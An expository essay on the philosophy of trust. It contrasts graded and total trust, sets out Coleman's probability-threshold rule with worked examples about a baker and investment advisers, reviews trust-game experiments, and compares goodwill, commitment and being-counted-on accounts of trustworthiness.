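# Graded and Total Trust: What Philosophers Say About Relying on Others

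## What trust is, and the ways it can be graded or total

Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another person and expects that person to come through. People trust friends to keep secrets and strangers to give them directions in a foreign city, and without trust they could plan and know very little. Trust is also risky, because people can be harmed when those they depend on fail them. Philosophers ask what trust is, when it makes sense, and how far it should go. The subject is fairly new. Aquinas wrote about faith and hope in God, and Locke about trust in governments, but when the moral philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), looked for a general account of the morality of trusting other people, she found none.

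A married couple hire a babysitter for an evening. They trust her to keep their son safe and to ring if something goes wrong. They do not trust her with their bank account or the choice of his school, which is no slight on her, because nobody has asked her to handle those things. If they learn that she slept through her last job, they will find someone else. The couple trust each other in a different way. Neither could list everything they trust the other to do, and neither rings home to check. If a neighbour told the wife a damaging story about her husband, she might well refuse to believe it, and many people would think better of her for that.

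The trust that the couple place in the babysitter is graded: it varies in amount or scope, and it changes with the evidence. People often speak of the trust between spouses as total. That word covers several different things, which are easy to run together, and pulling them apart requires a clearer view of what trust is. (In what follows the trustor is the one who trusts, and the trustee the one in whom the trustor places trust.)

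Baier observes that a trustee, even a babysitter, nearly always has some discretion. A child sent to post a letter at the corner may also need to use judgement. If the mailbox is sealed, as the authorities in Washington once sealed mailboxes for Inauguration Day, the parent is trusting the child to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home. But discretion has limits, and most people can pick up the cues to where they are. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it.

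### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance with something added. Richard Holton, in a 1994 paper, defined relying on something as planning on the supposition that it will happen. Carolyn McLeod, who sets out this definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, notes that the person who relies may still have doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives two examples, that people rely on chairs to hold them and on the temperature not to drop by twenty degrees. Few philosophers would say that anyone trusts a chair, although C. Thi Nguyen has argued that people can trust objects too.

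Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when the other person fails. A trustee who fails may have betrayed the trustor, or at least let her down. For example, a babysitter who leaves the child alone to go to a party has betrayed the parents. Where there was only reliance, failure only disappoints. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been late and cross, but he would not have betrayed them.

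People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier writes that after a poisoner has tampered with the food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can still count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and on the fear that a new security guard inspires. Paul Faulkner (2017) similarly observes in *The Problem of Trust* that circumstances can force a person to rely on others, whereas someone who trusts relies willingly. She lowers her guard and is reassured by the thought that the other person is trustworthy. For example, she leaves her closed diary on the desk where her partner will see it.

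Baier argues that betrayal is possible when the trustor depends on the trustee's goodwill toward her, rather than on his habits, fear or greed. Holton replied with the case of a swindler who writes to a generous widow for money. He depends on her goodwill, and his plan would fail without it, but he does not trust her. Jason D’Cruz strengthens the example in *Trust and Distrust* (2020). If the swindler asks for 1,000 dollars to "release" an inheritance of a million and his target sees through the scheme, it would be ridiculous for the swindler to feel betrayed.

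Holton located the missing ingredient in the trustor's stance. To take the *participant stance* toward people is to treat them as responsible for what they do, so that one can resent them or thank them for it. The alternative is to treat them as objects whose behaviour one predicts and manages. The swindler manages the widow much as a burglar works a lock. Trust, for Holton, is reliance from the participant stance, and it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. (His other well-known case, a drama-class circle in which each student falls backwards into the arms of the rest, concerns whether people can decide to trust.)

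McLeod reports the main objections to this account. Karen Jones and Philip Nickel argue that it does not explain when feeling betrayed is justified. If a babysitter failed to turn up because a lorry had hit her car, for example, parents who felt betrayed would be mistaken about her. Katherine Hawley objects that a person can take the participant stance toward someone, and rely on her, without trusting her in the matter at hand. Hawley's partner might count on her for dinner every night while knowing that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If she failed to cook one evening, he would have no reason to feel betrayed.

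Hawley proposes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. The trickster seems to be a problem for this account too, because he relies on his victim's promise to pay. Hawley answers that a victim of fraud only mistakenly believes he has a commitment, and that the trickster knows this. D'Cruz thinks this is a good answer, and it does seem to resolve the case. Andrew Kirton gives an example that is harder to answer, in which an enlisted sailor was struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers sat in lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to take officers first. They did their duty, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed. If this was trust, he trusted people to break a commitment. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, which disagrees with both Baier and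 Holton, raises a more radical doubt. It starts from the observation that practical reasons can lead a person to rely but not to trust, which makes it puzzling that trust should involve reliance at all.

None of this seriously undermines Baier's test for ordinary cases. Her critics mostly accept that betrayal distinguishes trust from reliance, but they disagree about why. *Therapeutic trust* is a harder case for the test. Here a trustor who has doubts goes ahead in the hope of making the trustee more trustworthy, as when parents leave teenagers in charge of the house while half expecting a party. If the teenagers throw one, the parents may well be disappointed, but it is less clear that the teenagers have betrayed them. McLeod treats therapeutic trust as unusual for this reason, which seems fair.

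### Trusting someone, and trusting someone to do something

The couple's trust in the babysitter fits the pattern "A trusts B to do X", which philosophers call *three-place trust* because it has three blanks to fill. Baier prefers a variant in which A trusts B with some valued thing, such as a child or a reputation, and D'Cruz, in *Trust within Limits* (2018), prefers one in which A trusts B within a domain. The couple's trust in each other fits "A trusts B", or *two-place trust*, which specifies no task. Someone who assumes the best of people in general fits the one-place form, "A is trusting", which specifies neither a task nor a trustee. Philosophers agree that people use all of these forms but dispute which is basic.

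Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, defends the two-place form of trust, "A trusts B", but gives good reason to deny that it means "A trusts B to do anything whatever". A wife may trust her husband without trusting him to cut her hair or land a plane, and there is always a limit to what one person will trust another to do. Nor is there any particular task for which A must rely on B in order to trust him. But if A trusts B, there must be something that A trusts B to do. The reverse does not hold, since a customer can trust a mechanic to give an honest quote without trusting him more generally. Similarly, a trusting person need not trust everyone she meets.

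The absence of trust is different from distrust. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no evidence about them in that area. To distrust them, he would have to think badly of them in some way, for instance as careless or dishonest. A scale of graded trust that runs from full trust down to none therefore does not include distrust. The babysitter whom the parents have not asked to manage their savings is at zero on that scale, and she has no reason to take offence.

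### Five ways for trust to be total

Philosophers have no agreed list of the ways trust can be total. The list below, which comes from no single author, combines five features that the literature tends to discuss separately. Trust can be unlimited in each of them.

| Respect | Trust is total when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | it covers everything the trustor cares about | A believer places her whole life in God's hands |
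| Confidence | the trustor has no doubt that the trustee will come through | A child is sure that her parents will look after her health |
| Checking | the trustor does nothing to verify what the trustee does | A driver accepts a mechanic's quote and never asks for a second one |
| Contrary evidence | evidence against the trustee does not reduce the trust | A man goes on trusting a friend's innocence in the face of strong evidence of guilt |
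| Withdrawal | nothing the trustee could do would end the trust | A mother knows that her son has stolen from her, still counts on him, and would do so after any further theft |

Unlimited scope is the rarest of these, at least among human beings. Baier calls trust in God "total" because whatever a believer cares about will not thrive if God wills otherwise. Strictly speaking, this makes the believer's dependence total, and dependence is not enough to produce trust, since Baier notes that some theists respond to it with curses or despair. McLeod remarks that complete trust between people is rare, and Faulkner's limit applies to even the closest of them. So when spouses describe their trust as total, they can hardly mean that its scope is unlimited, and must have in mind one or more of the other rows.

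Trust can be total in one respect and graded in another. A patient under anaesthetic does not check her surgeon's work, and in Baier's view she could not sensibly dictate it either, because she must leave him to decide what needs doing. But she trusts him only about surgery, not about her pension, and she may have chosen him after comparing the results of several hospitals. Her trust is total in that she does not check his work, but it is narrow in scope and was open to evidence when she gave it. A young child's trust combines these features differently. Baier thinks that a child can have "complete confidence" that many of the goods she cares about, though not all goods, are safe with her parents. Baier adds that the child's trust lasts until her parents unmistakably betray it, so it can be withdrawn, but only on strong grounds.

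Confidence and checking often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. Parents who let a teenager drive the family car to a summer job may first buy extra insurance because they have some doubt, but the insurance does not seem to undermine their trust. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A trusts B to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows him the whole way. A may have been nearly certain of B when she started the engine, but following him makes it hard to say she still trusts him. Checking can also go with full confidence, as when an airline requires a co-pilot to read through a checklist with a captain whose competence she has never doubted. The chapter *Baier's Hume* records that Baier listed both extremes among the ways trust goes wrong. Trust can shrink into constant vigilance, or it can grow until the trustor will not check anything for fear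 of giving insult.

The last two rows are closer to each other, but they also differ. The man who trusts in his friend's innocence is unmoved by the evidence against the friend, though he might still drop him at once on hearing him confess. The mother in the final row knows exactly what her son did and may expect him to do it again, so her confidence is low. If she trusts him at all, she does so in something like the therapeutic way, but there is no point at which she would stop.

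Confidence and resistance to evidence are strictly connected in one case. If a trustor is completely confident in the mathematical sense, she assigns a probability of one to the trustee's coming through, and nothing she learns can lower it under the ordinary rule for revising probabilities. That rule only redistributes probability among possibilities she has not already ruled out. In ordinary speech, "complete confidence" means something weaker. Baier's child has complete confidence in her parents partly because she has plenty of evidence about what they care for, and she could in principle get evidence to the contrary.

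These differences affect what an argument for total trust can establish. If checking up on a friend damages the friendship, that is a reason not to go looking for evidence. It would take a separate argument to show that one should also ignore evidence that arrives unasked, such as the neighbour's story about the husband.

### Justified trust and well-grounded trust

Philosophers evaluate trust as well as describe it, and they call it *warranted* when it is as it should be. McLeod distinguishes two meanings of the word that are easily confused. Trust is *justified* when the trustor has good grounds for it, such as strong evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trustee is in fact trustworthy.

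Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Suppose a retired teacher hands her savings to an investment adviser. She has spoken to clients of his she knows personally and looked up his licence, and for ten years his statements have matched the payments into her account. But he has been paying his old clients with his new clients' money. Her trust is justified, since she did what a careful person would do and all the evidence she found suggested he was honest. It is not well-grounded, because he is dishonest, and one day she will lose her savings. Her brother picks an adviser because he likes the man's tie, and the adviser happens to be honest, so the brother's trust is well-grounded but has no justification.

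Baier's point about discretion helps explain why frauds of this kind last. Anyone who leaves decisions to a trustee becomes vulnerable to harm she has not yet noticed and to disguised ill will. A negligent surgeon can pass off a botched operation as an honest judgement that turned out badly. If the patient believes him, he keeps her trust and the opportunity to harm her again. She cannot remove this danger by taking away all his discretion, because his freedom to decide makes him useful to her.

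Whether trust is well-grounded depends on what trustworthiness is, and theories of trustworthiness differ. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people want to maintain their relationship with the trustor and therefore count her interests among their own. McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, challenges this with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants them around to daydream about. The women don't know his motive and have no cause for complaint about his conduct. He is trustworthy by Hardin's standard, but McLeod says he is merely reliable, and that the women would agree if they knew why he had hired them. If she is right, their trust could be justified for an entire career without ever being well-grounded.

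A person can also lose her justification for trust when the trustee has not changed. Suppose the teacher learns that for most of those ten years a regulator had a monitor in the adviser's office, so he could not have stolen from her even if he had wanted to. His track record is now much weaker evidence that she can trust him. Philosophers call such information a *defeater*, meaning that it removes or outweighs a person's justification for a belief or for trust. D'Cruz uses a similar case to argue that losing one's grounds for trust need not lead to distrust. The teacher knew less about the adviser than she thought, but she has learned nothing bad about him, and she may reasonably leave her money where it is while she finds out more.

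Total trust may also be warranted in one sense but not the other. If an adviser is completely honest and competent, a client who never checks his work has placed her trust well, even if she came to trust him carelessly. It is much less clear whether she is justified in never checking, because a fraud's client might have exactly the same statements as she does.

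## Trust as an estimate that follows the evidence

On the fully graded view, to trust someone is always to think it likely enough that he will do what one needs him to do, and a reasonable trustor raises or lowers her estimate as evidence comes in. A couple who would drop their babysitter on hearing that she slept through her last job treat their trust in her this way, much like a forecast. The view would explain why trust comes in degrees, and it gives a definite answer to how much trust is too much. Critics think it describes something other than trust. They are partly right, but much of the view holds up.

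### A probability and a threshold

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known version in 1988. He defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another person or group will perform some action. A subjective probability is a person's own degree of confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so two people with different evidence can reasonably have different ones. Bocconi FinTech Lab's *The role of trust in economics and finance* quotes the full definition, which adds two conditions. The trustor makes her assessment before she can monitor the action (or regardless of whether she ever can), and the action must affect what she does. The babysitter's employers fit both conditions, because they must decide before they know how the evening will go and will book a restaurant only if they expect it to go well.

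In a passage quoted in *The practice of trust*, Gambetta says that when we call someone trustworthy, we mean the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. His view therefore combines an estimate that can take any value with a cut-off above which the trustor goes ahead. *Can We See It?* compares trust to light because people can talk about both in two ways. Trust is a matter of probability while someone is making up her mind, but once she decides, she either trusts or she doesn't. This seems right for many cases but not all, since a lender who is unsure of a borrower can lend him less.

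Gambetta's definition does not set the cut-off. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman gives a rule for setting it, which he introduces with a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. One Friday afternoon, a prominent Norwegian shipowner rang the bank. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager had arranged for an Amsterdam bank to pay, without anyone signing anything. Coleman thinks the manager was weighing the same things a rational person weighs before placing a bet: how much he could win, how much he could lose, and how likely he was to win.

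Suppose the trustor gains G if the trustee honours her trust and loses L if he does not, where both amounts are measured against what would happen if she did not trust him at all. Let p be the probability that he honours it. Her expected gain from trusting is then

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's own version of the rule, which is to trust when

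p / (1 − p) > L / G.

In words, the odds that the trustee is trustworthy must be greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. The same condition, solved for p, is

p > L / (L + G).

If the Hambros manager valued the shipowner's future business at £10,000, for example, he needed to be more than 95% sure of getting the £200,000 back. If he valued it at £2,000, he needed to be 99% sure. Coleman notes that the manager knew his possible loss precisely but could only guess at the gain, so he could not have known exactly how sure he needed to be.

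Coleman thinks that the probability is often the hardest of the three quantities to know, and that this is why merchant bankers care so much about information. They want to move their estimate as far as possible from the threshold where the decision could go either way. So information is most useful to a trustor who is close to that threshold. A banker who needs to be 95% sure and is 96% sure has good reason to make another phone call, while one who is already 99.99% sure would probably be wasting his time.

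A trustor can also rely on someone else's estimate. Coleman tells of a farmer whose hay baler broke down when rain was on the way. A neighbour fetched a second farmer, who baled the whole field and asked only for the cost of his gasoline. The second farmer had never met the first and presumably hoped for similar help one day. He relied on the neighbour's judgement of the first farmer, much as the Amsterdam bank relied on Hambros and needed no opinion of its own about the shipowner.

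Coleman's rule assumes that the trustor neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. But a small bank that would be ruined by losing £200,000 should demand better odds than Hambros did. The rule can account for this if we measure L and G by how much the outcomes matter to the trustor, rather than in pounds. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the rule harder to test, because an observer can always explain someone's refusal to trust by supposing that she had a lot to lose.

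### Nine promises kept and one broken

A café owner pays a baker in advance each week for Saturday's bread. If he delivers, she is £10 better off than if she had used her usual wholesaler, and if he doesn't, she is £40 worse off. Her loss L is £40 and her gain G is £10, so her threshold is 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8.

She also needs a way to get from the baker's record to a probability. The simplest method is to assume that he keeps promises at some fixed long-run rate and to treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before she has any evidence, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Given k kept promises and b broken ones, the probability that he will keep the next one is then (k + 1) / (k + b + 2). This is the same as starting the count with one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one.

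| Baker's record | Her estimate | Odds | At a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1 to 1 | Don't order |
| 9 kept, 1 broken | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5 to 1 | Order |
| 9 kept, 2 broken | 10/13 = 0.77 | 3.3 to 1 | Stop ordering |
| 11 kept, 2 broken | 12/15 = 0.80 | 4 to 1 | Indifferent |
| 12 kept, 2 broken | 13/16 = 0.81 | 4.3 to 1 | Order again |

After nine kept promises and one broken one, she should trust him. A second broken promise lowers her estimate of his reliability below the threshold for trust, and three more kept promises bring it back above. The estimate moves by a few hundredths each time, and her behaviour changes only because it crosses the threshold.

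One weakness of the method is that it ignores the order of events. A baker who broke his first two promises and then kept twelve gets the same 0.81 as one who kept twelve and then broke two, although most café owners would feel much better about the first. They would suspect that the second baker had changed, but the method assumes that each baker keeps promises at a fixed rate. A more complicated model could give recent events more weight.

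A second, more serious problem with this rule is that she would never place a first order, because her estimate is 0.5 when she has no record. Once she has stopped ordering, it is unclear how she would observe those three further kept promises. They would have to come from elsewhere, such as smaller orders with less at stake or other cafés that still buy from him. She might also decide that an early order is worth more than the £10, because what she learns about him will be useful for years.

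### Hardin on interests and experience

*Altruismus, Moralität und Vertrauen* ("altruism, morality and trust") objects that Coleman's rule takes the probability as given. Coleman shows that one egoist with no conscience may rationally trust another, but only if neither thinks strategically. If the baker is such an egoist and will never deal with the café again, he has no reason to deliver once he has the café owner's money. She can work this out, so she has no reason to pay him. What a trustee will do, unlike the weather, depends on what he stands to gain, so a good estimate of it must take account of his reasons.

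Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness fills this gap. On his account, a trustee counts the trustor's interests among his own because he wants the relationship to last. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest" in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which InterPARES Trust quotes. Suppose the baker makes £5 a week from the café's order and could make £60, as much as twelve weeks of orders, by taking an advance payment and disappearing. He does better to deliver if he expects the café to keep buying from him for years, but perhaps not if he plans to retire next month. The café owner can learn a lot about what he will do by finding out about his retirement plans, even though they aren't part of his record.

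Lloyd Carr's *Trust – distinguishing forms, kinds, and degrees* quotes a 2006 passage in which Hardin lists a trustee's moral commitments and character alongside his interests, and says that what we know of these "constitutes our degree of trust or distrust." On this view, trust comes in degrees because knowledge does, and the trustor doesn't make a separate choice about how much to trust someone after learning about him.

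Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, complains that accounts of trust often rest on objective assessments of risks and benefits. Real people have to choose based on what they happen to know, and much of that comes from their own past. Someone with bad early experiences may, without any mistake in reasoning, trust less for the rest of her life and miss many chances to gain from cooperation.

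The café example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the baker keeps 90% of his promises. He is worth trusting, because his bread would earn the café owner £5 a week on average. But he has about a 30% chance of breaking two or more of his first eleven promises. If he does, a café owner who follows the rule will drop him, and if she never hears of him again, she won't discover that she was unlucky. Too little trust can therefore last indefinitely, whereas people who trust too much tend to get hurt, notice, and correct their mistake.

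### What a track record cannot show

A trustee with a perfect record may still fail. One who fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at 300 tasks in a row, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. After 300 successes, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that his failure rate is no higher than about 1%. That is far more reassurance than the café owner needs. But someone whose possible loss is a thousand times her possible gain has a threshold of about 0.999, and on the uniform prior 300 successes give an estimate of only 301/302, or 0.997. She would need to see 1,000 successes in a row. People who trust anaesthetists and pilots must be drawing on something besides a record of that kind, such as what they know about training and licensing.

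A longer record would solve that problem, but an honest trustee and a patient fraud may still have identical records. Bayes' theorem, the ordinary rule for revising probabilities, makes this second problem precise. The odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

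Suppose that of every 100 investment advisers, 90 are honest, 5 are careless cheats who break half their promises, and 5 are patient frauds who keep every promise until a client hands over enough to be worth stealing. A client who has seen her adviser keep ten small promises can nearly rule out the careless cheats, because only about one in a thousand of them would have kept all ten. Her probability that the adviser is honest rises from 0.90 to about 0.947. More small kept promises can't raise it past that figure, because the odds of an honest adviser against a patient fraud stay at 18 to 1 however many are kept. If she needs a probability of 0.98 before handing over her life savings, small kept promises alone will never be enough.

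The retired teacher with the dishonest adviser was in roughly this position, and ten more years of accurate statements would have given her little more reason to trust him. She needed evidence that an honest adviser could provide but a patient fraud could not, such as an independent bank's confirmation that it held her money. She could also have learned something from how he behaved when he could steal a large sum undetected, but a client can rarely arrange such a test, and an adviser who suspects one will behave well.

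A record at low stakes can mislead even when the trustee is honest. Nooteboom (2005), in *Framing, attribution and scripts in the development of trust*, treats trust as depending on the trustor, the trustee, the kind of behaviour and the circumstances. Circumstances matter because even a sincerely loyal person may give in under enough temptation or pressure. If the café owner pays the baker £2,000 in advance for a wedding, he can gain as much by disappearing as he would earn from nearly eight years of her weekly orders. His record with Saturday bread is weak evidence of what he would do then. Asking him would not help much either, because he may not know himself until the temptation is close.

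Records also need interpreting. Nooteboom points out that failures can come from incompetence, lack of resources or accident as well as from opportunism, and that opportunists will claim mishaps. A trustor who feels very vulnerable may make the opposite mistake and see opportunism where there was only bad luck. Suppose the baker says a broken-down van caused his second missed delivery. If the café owner believes him and leaves that week out of her count, her estimate stays at 0.83 and she keeps ordering. If she doesn't, it drops to 0.77 and she stops. She can't use the formula to decide whether to count that week, because it starts from a count of broken promises and someone has to decide what counts as one.

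### The trust game

Economists have tried to measure trust by watching what people do with money. In the standard experiment, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, each person in one room was paired anonymously with someone in another. Everyone received $10. A player in the first room could send any part of her $10 to her partner, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The partner then decided how much, if anything, to send back. A purely selfish partner would keep everything, so a sender who expected selfishness would send nothing.

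Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something. They sent an average of $5.16 and got back $4.66, so trusting lost them a little money. In a second version, 28 new pairs first saw a summary of how the earlier players had behaved. These senders sent about the same amount, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46.

Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin pooled 162 replications of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants, in a 2011 meta-analysis. Senders sent about half of what they had, and their partners returned about 37% of the money available to them. When the experimenter triples the amount sent, senders break even at a return of one third, so trusting earned them a little money on average. People sent less in Africa than in North America, and the amount they sent also depended on details of the experiment, such as whether their partner was real or simulated.

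These results are a problem for the view that trustworthiness is entirely a matter of encapsulated interest. The players were anonymous and had no relationship to continue, yet many returned money. Hardin can reply that the senders were relying on what they knew of people's moral commitments, which he also counts as relevant knowledge. This is fair, but it explains the results entirely by moral commitments rather than by encapsulated interest.

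It is less clear that the game measures trust, because a sender may simply be generous. In 2004, James Cox compared the ordinary game with a version in which the partner could not send anything back. Senders gave about $6 in the ordinary game and about $3.60 in the other. Nobody in the second version was trusting anyone, so something like generosity seems to account for more than half the money sent in the ordinary game.

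Sending might also reflect a taste for gambling, though the evidence for this is weaker. Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson (2004) found no relation between how people chose among gambles and whether they chose to trust. The game therefore probably does not merely measure appetite for risk, though one experiment cannot rule out a modest correlation. Overall, the amount one person sends is poor evidence of how much she trusts her partner. Differences between groups are more informative, provided the experimenters measure generosity separately.

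People in these games also may not reason as Coleman and Hardin suppose. Anthony Evans and Joachim Krueger, with colleagues, have tracked which facts people look at before they decide. Many never consider what the trustee stands to gain by keeping the money, which they would need to know to estimate whether he will. The graded view could still be right about how people should trust, but it seems too tidy as a description of how they think.

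### Whether an updating trustor can trust completely

An obvious objection to the graded view is that it makes all trust partial. A trustor who follows the evidence can be very confident but never certain, because on the uniform prior no finite run of successes raises the estimate to 1. Yet people say they trust their husbands or their oldest friends completely, and they do not seem to mean only that they are very confident in them.

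If complete trust requires a probability of exactly 1, someone who updates her trust on evidence cannot have it, and she has good reason not to want it. A woman might be 99.9% sure that her business partner is honest, which is odds of 999 to 1. She then finds documents that would be 1,000 times more likely to exist if he were dishonest than if he were honest. Her new odds are 999 to 1,000, so her probability falls to about 0.5. A second woman who started at exactly 1 would stay there, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Their starting probabilities differed by only 0.001, and nobody watching the two women before the documents turned up could have told them apart.

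People who say they trust someone completely probably don't mean that they are in the second woman's state of mind. In *Full Belief*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg begins by asking whether full belief exists. He notes that on Rudolf Carnap's view, every statement gets a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person believes it. Full belief would then most naturally be a probability of 1, which hardly anything outside logic and mathematics seems to deserve. But one can also call a person completely confident when her remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision she is likely to face. If she gives a probability of 0.999 that someone won't betray her, she will rely on him whenever she stands to lose less than 999 times what she stands to gain. In nearly all of ordinary life she will act like someone with no doubts, and she may never think about the possibility of betrayal. That seems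 to be enough for complete trust in the everyday sense.

In one famous case, certainty even seems to rule out trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Hardin's example of a man who holds a gun to another's head. The gunman knows that his victim has an overwhelming interest in doing as he says, and Hardin thinks this degree of certainty makes trust irrelevant. Nooteboom similarly finds it odd to speak of trust when someone is certain what the other person will do. If they are right, someone who assigns a probability of 1 to another person's action does not trust that person at all, let alone to the highest degree.

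The gunman's confidence fails to be trust because it comes from the gun and not, it seems, because he is certain. If he were only 95% sure of his victim, because the gun sometimes jams, he still would not be trusting him. Meanwhile, a wife who had no doubt that her husband would collect their son from school would surely be trusting him to do it.

The "always partial" objection is therefore weaker than it looks, at least as it applies to confidence. It has more force when applied to trust that is total in the sense that it would survive any evidence, because on the graded view such trust is a mistake. Some philosophers also think that merely estimating the risk that a friend will let you down already means distrusting him. If they are right, the graded view has a problem whether or not confidence can reach 1.

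### Betrayal

The gunman also illustrates an older objection to accounts like Gambetta's, which Karen Jones called "risk-assessment views", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On these views, people trust someone whenever they think the risk of relying on that person is low, and that person is trustworthy if willing to perform, for whatever reason. Jones objected that these views make no attempt to separate trust from mere reliance, so that even Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him if they were sure enough of his punctuality.

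One reply is that betrayal is another loss to count. If being let down by a person hurts more than losing the same amount by bad luck, the trustor should include the extra hurt in L, which raises her threshold. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) found good experimental evidence for this. They offered people a choice between a certain 10 points and a risky option that gave either 15 or 8, and asked how likely the 15 would have to be before they would take the risk. On points alone, L is 2 and G is 5, so Coleman's threshold is 2/7, or 0.29. The average answer was 0.37 when chance decided the outcome, and 0.54 when another person decided and would profit from giving the participant 8.

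With G held at 5, a threshold of 0.37 corresponds to a loss of about 2.9 points, and a threshold of 0.54 to a loss of about 5.9. The prospect of betrayal therefore roughly doubled what the participants felt they had to lose. Envy of the other player's winnings does not seem to explain the increase, because the average threshold was only 0.32 when chance decided the outcome but a second person still collected the extra points. A defender of the graded view can accept these results without giving up Coleman's rule.

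Adding the pain of betrayal to L answers only part of Jones's complaint, though. It shows how much betrayal matters to people, but it assumes they can tell betrayal from bad luck, and Gambetta's definition does not explain how they do this. The probability that the baker delivers could be 0.95 because he takes his promises seriously, or because he is scared of the café owner's brother, who is a policeman. The expected gain is the same in both cases, but it seems natural to say that she trusts him only in the first.

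A better reply drops the claim that trust is only an estimate of performance. The trustor can instead estimate whether the trustee will come through *for the right sort of reason*, for instance because he has made a commitment and means to keep it, as Katherine Hawley's account suggests. Evidence can change this estimate too. If the café owner hears that the baker delivers only to customers with relatives in the police, she may still think the bread is just as likely to arrive, but she will think him much less trustworthy. This version loses some of the simplicity that made the graded view attractive, because motives are harder to observe than deliveries, but it keeps the central idea that the amount of trust should change with the evidence.

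That idea does not depend on Gambetta's definition. *The Value of Trust* distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it, and argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Someone can accept this and still agree with Jones that trust is more than a judgement of risk. The café owner may be right to feel betrayed when the baker lets her down, but she should still have taken his broken promises into account.

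## Which reasons can justify trust

To estimate whether a trustee will do what he is trusted to do, and for the right sort of reason, a trustor needs to know which reasons are the right sort. Philosophers have proposed three main candidates: he cares about the trustor, he has a commitment to keep, or he is responding to the fact that she is counting on him. Each proposal makes different evidence relevant. People also trust for reasons that have little to do with the trustee, as when parents trust a teenager because they think good parents should. It is much less clear that such reasons can justify trust.

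### Goodwill, commitments and being counted on

For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which means that they care about your interests because they are yours. An example from Kelsall's *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* (2022) shows the appeal of this idea. John tells Charlie a secret, and Charlie promises to keep it. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. If John found this out, he would be hurt and would hesitate to trust Charlie again, even though Charlie kept his promise. On Baier's account, John would be right, because Charlie was reliable but not trustworthy.

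But people also trust those who have no particular feelings about them. A customer can trust a brusque pharmacist to fill a prescription correctly without thinking he cares about her. Karen Jones, who once held a version of Baier's view, tried to cover such cases by counting conscientiousness as a kind of goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later decided that this made goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

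If trust depends on goodwill, the best evidence that someone can be trusted is how he behaves when he has nothing to gain. John could have learned a lot from how Charlie treated friends who had lost their money. The couple hiring a babysitter would want to know whether she is fond of their son.

On Hawley's account, to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment. Their reason for meeting it doesn't matter, so the account has no difficulty with the pharmacist. It also covers commitments to other people. A mother can trust her daughter's friend to drive the girl home from a party, even if he made the promise to the daughter and not the mother. But the account wrongly counts Charlie as trustworthy, because he kept his commitment. Kelsall gives another example, from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could sway him. Van Helsing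 is devoted to his friends but might desert them in some very unlikely situation. On Hawley's account, Renfield seems to be the more trustworthy of the two, which is hard to accept.

Parents who followed Hawley would find out what the babysitter had agreed to do and whether she had the skills to do it. They would also ask whether she tends to take on too much, since Hawley thinks trustworthy people avoid commitments they can't keep. A warm-hearted babysitter who says yes to everyone might do well on Baier's account and badly on Hawley's.

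Kelsall defends Hawley by pointing out that people always trust someone within a relationship. John trusted Charlie *as a friend*, and friends expect goodwill from each other. In a later paper, Kelsall adds that voters can trust a politician if they think he is committed to public service, whatever his reasons. This is a sensible way to reconcile the two accounts, and it explains why Charlie's motives matter when the pharmacist's don't. But on this view, Baier is right that motives matter in friendships and marriages, where people tend to care most about trust.

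Jones's later view is that a trustworthy person is someone competent for whom the fact that another person is counting on her is a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold a similar view. This kind of view explains well why betrayal hurts, because the trustee knew that someone depended on him and gave this too little weight. It also allows trustworthy people to act from love, duty or conscientiousness, while ruling out indifference and ill will. However, it seems to fail in the case of the daughter's friend. If he doesn't know that the mother is counting on him, that can't be his reason for acting, yet she still seems to trust him. McGeer and Pettit say that a trustor must make her reliance plain to the trustee, but Baier and Hawley think that people often trust others who don't know it.

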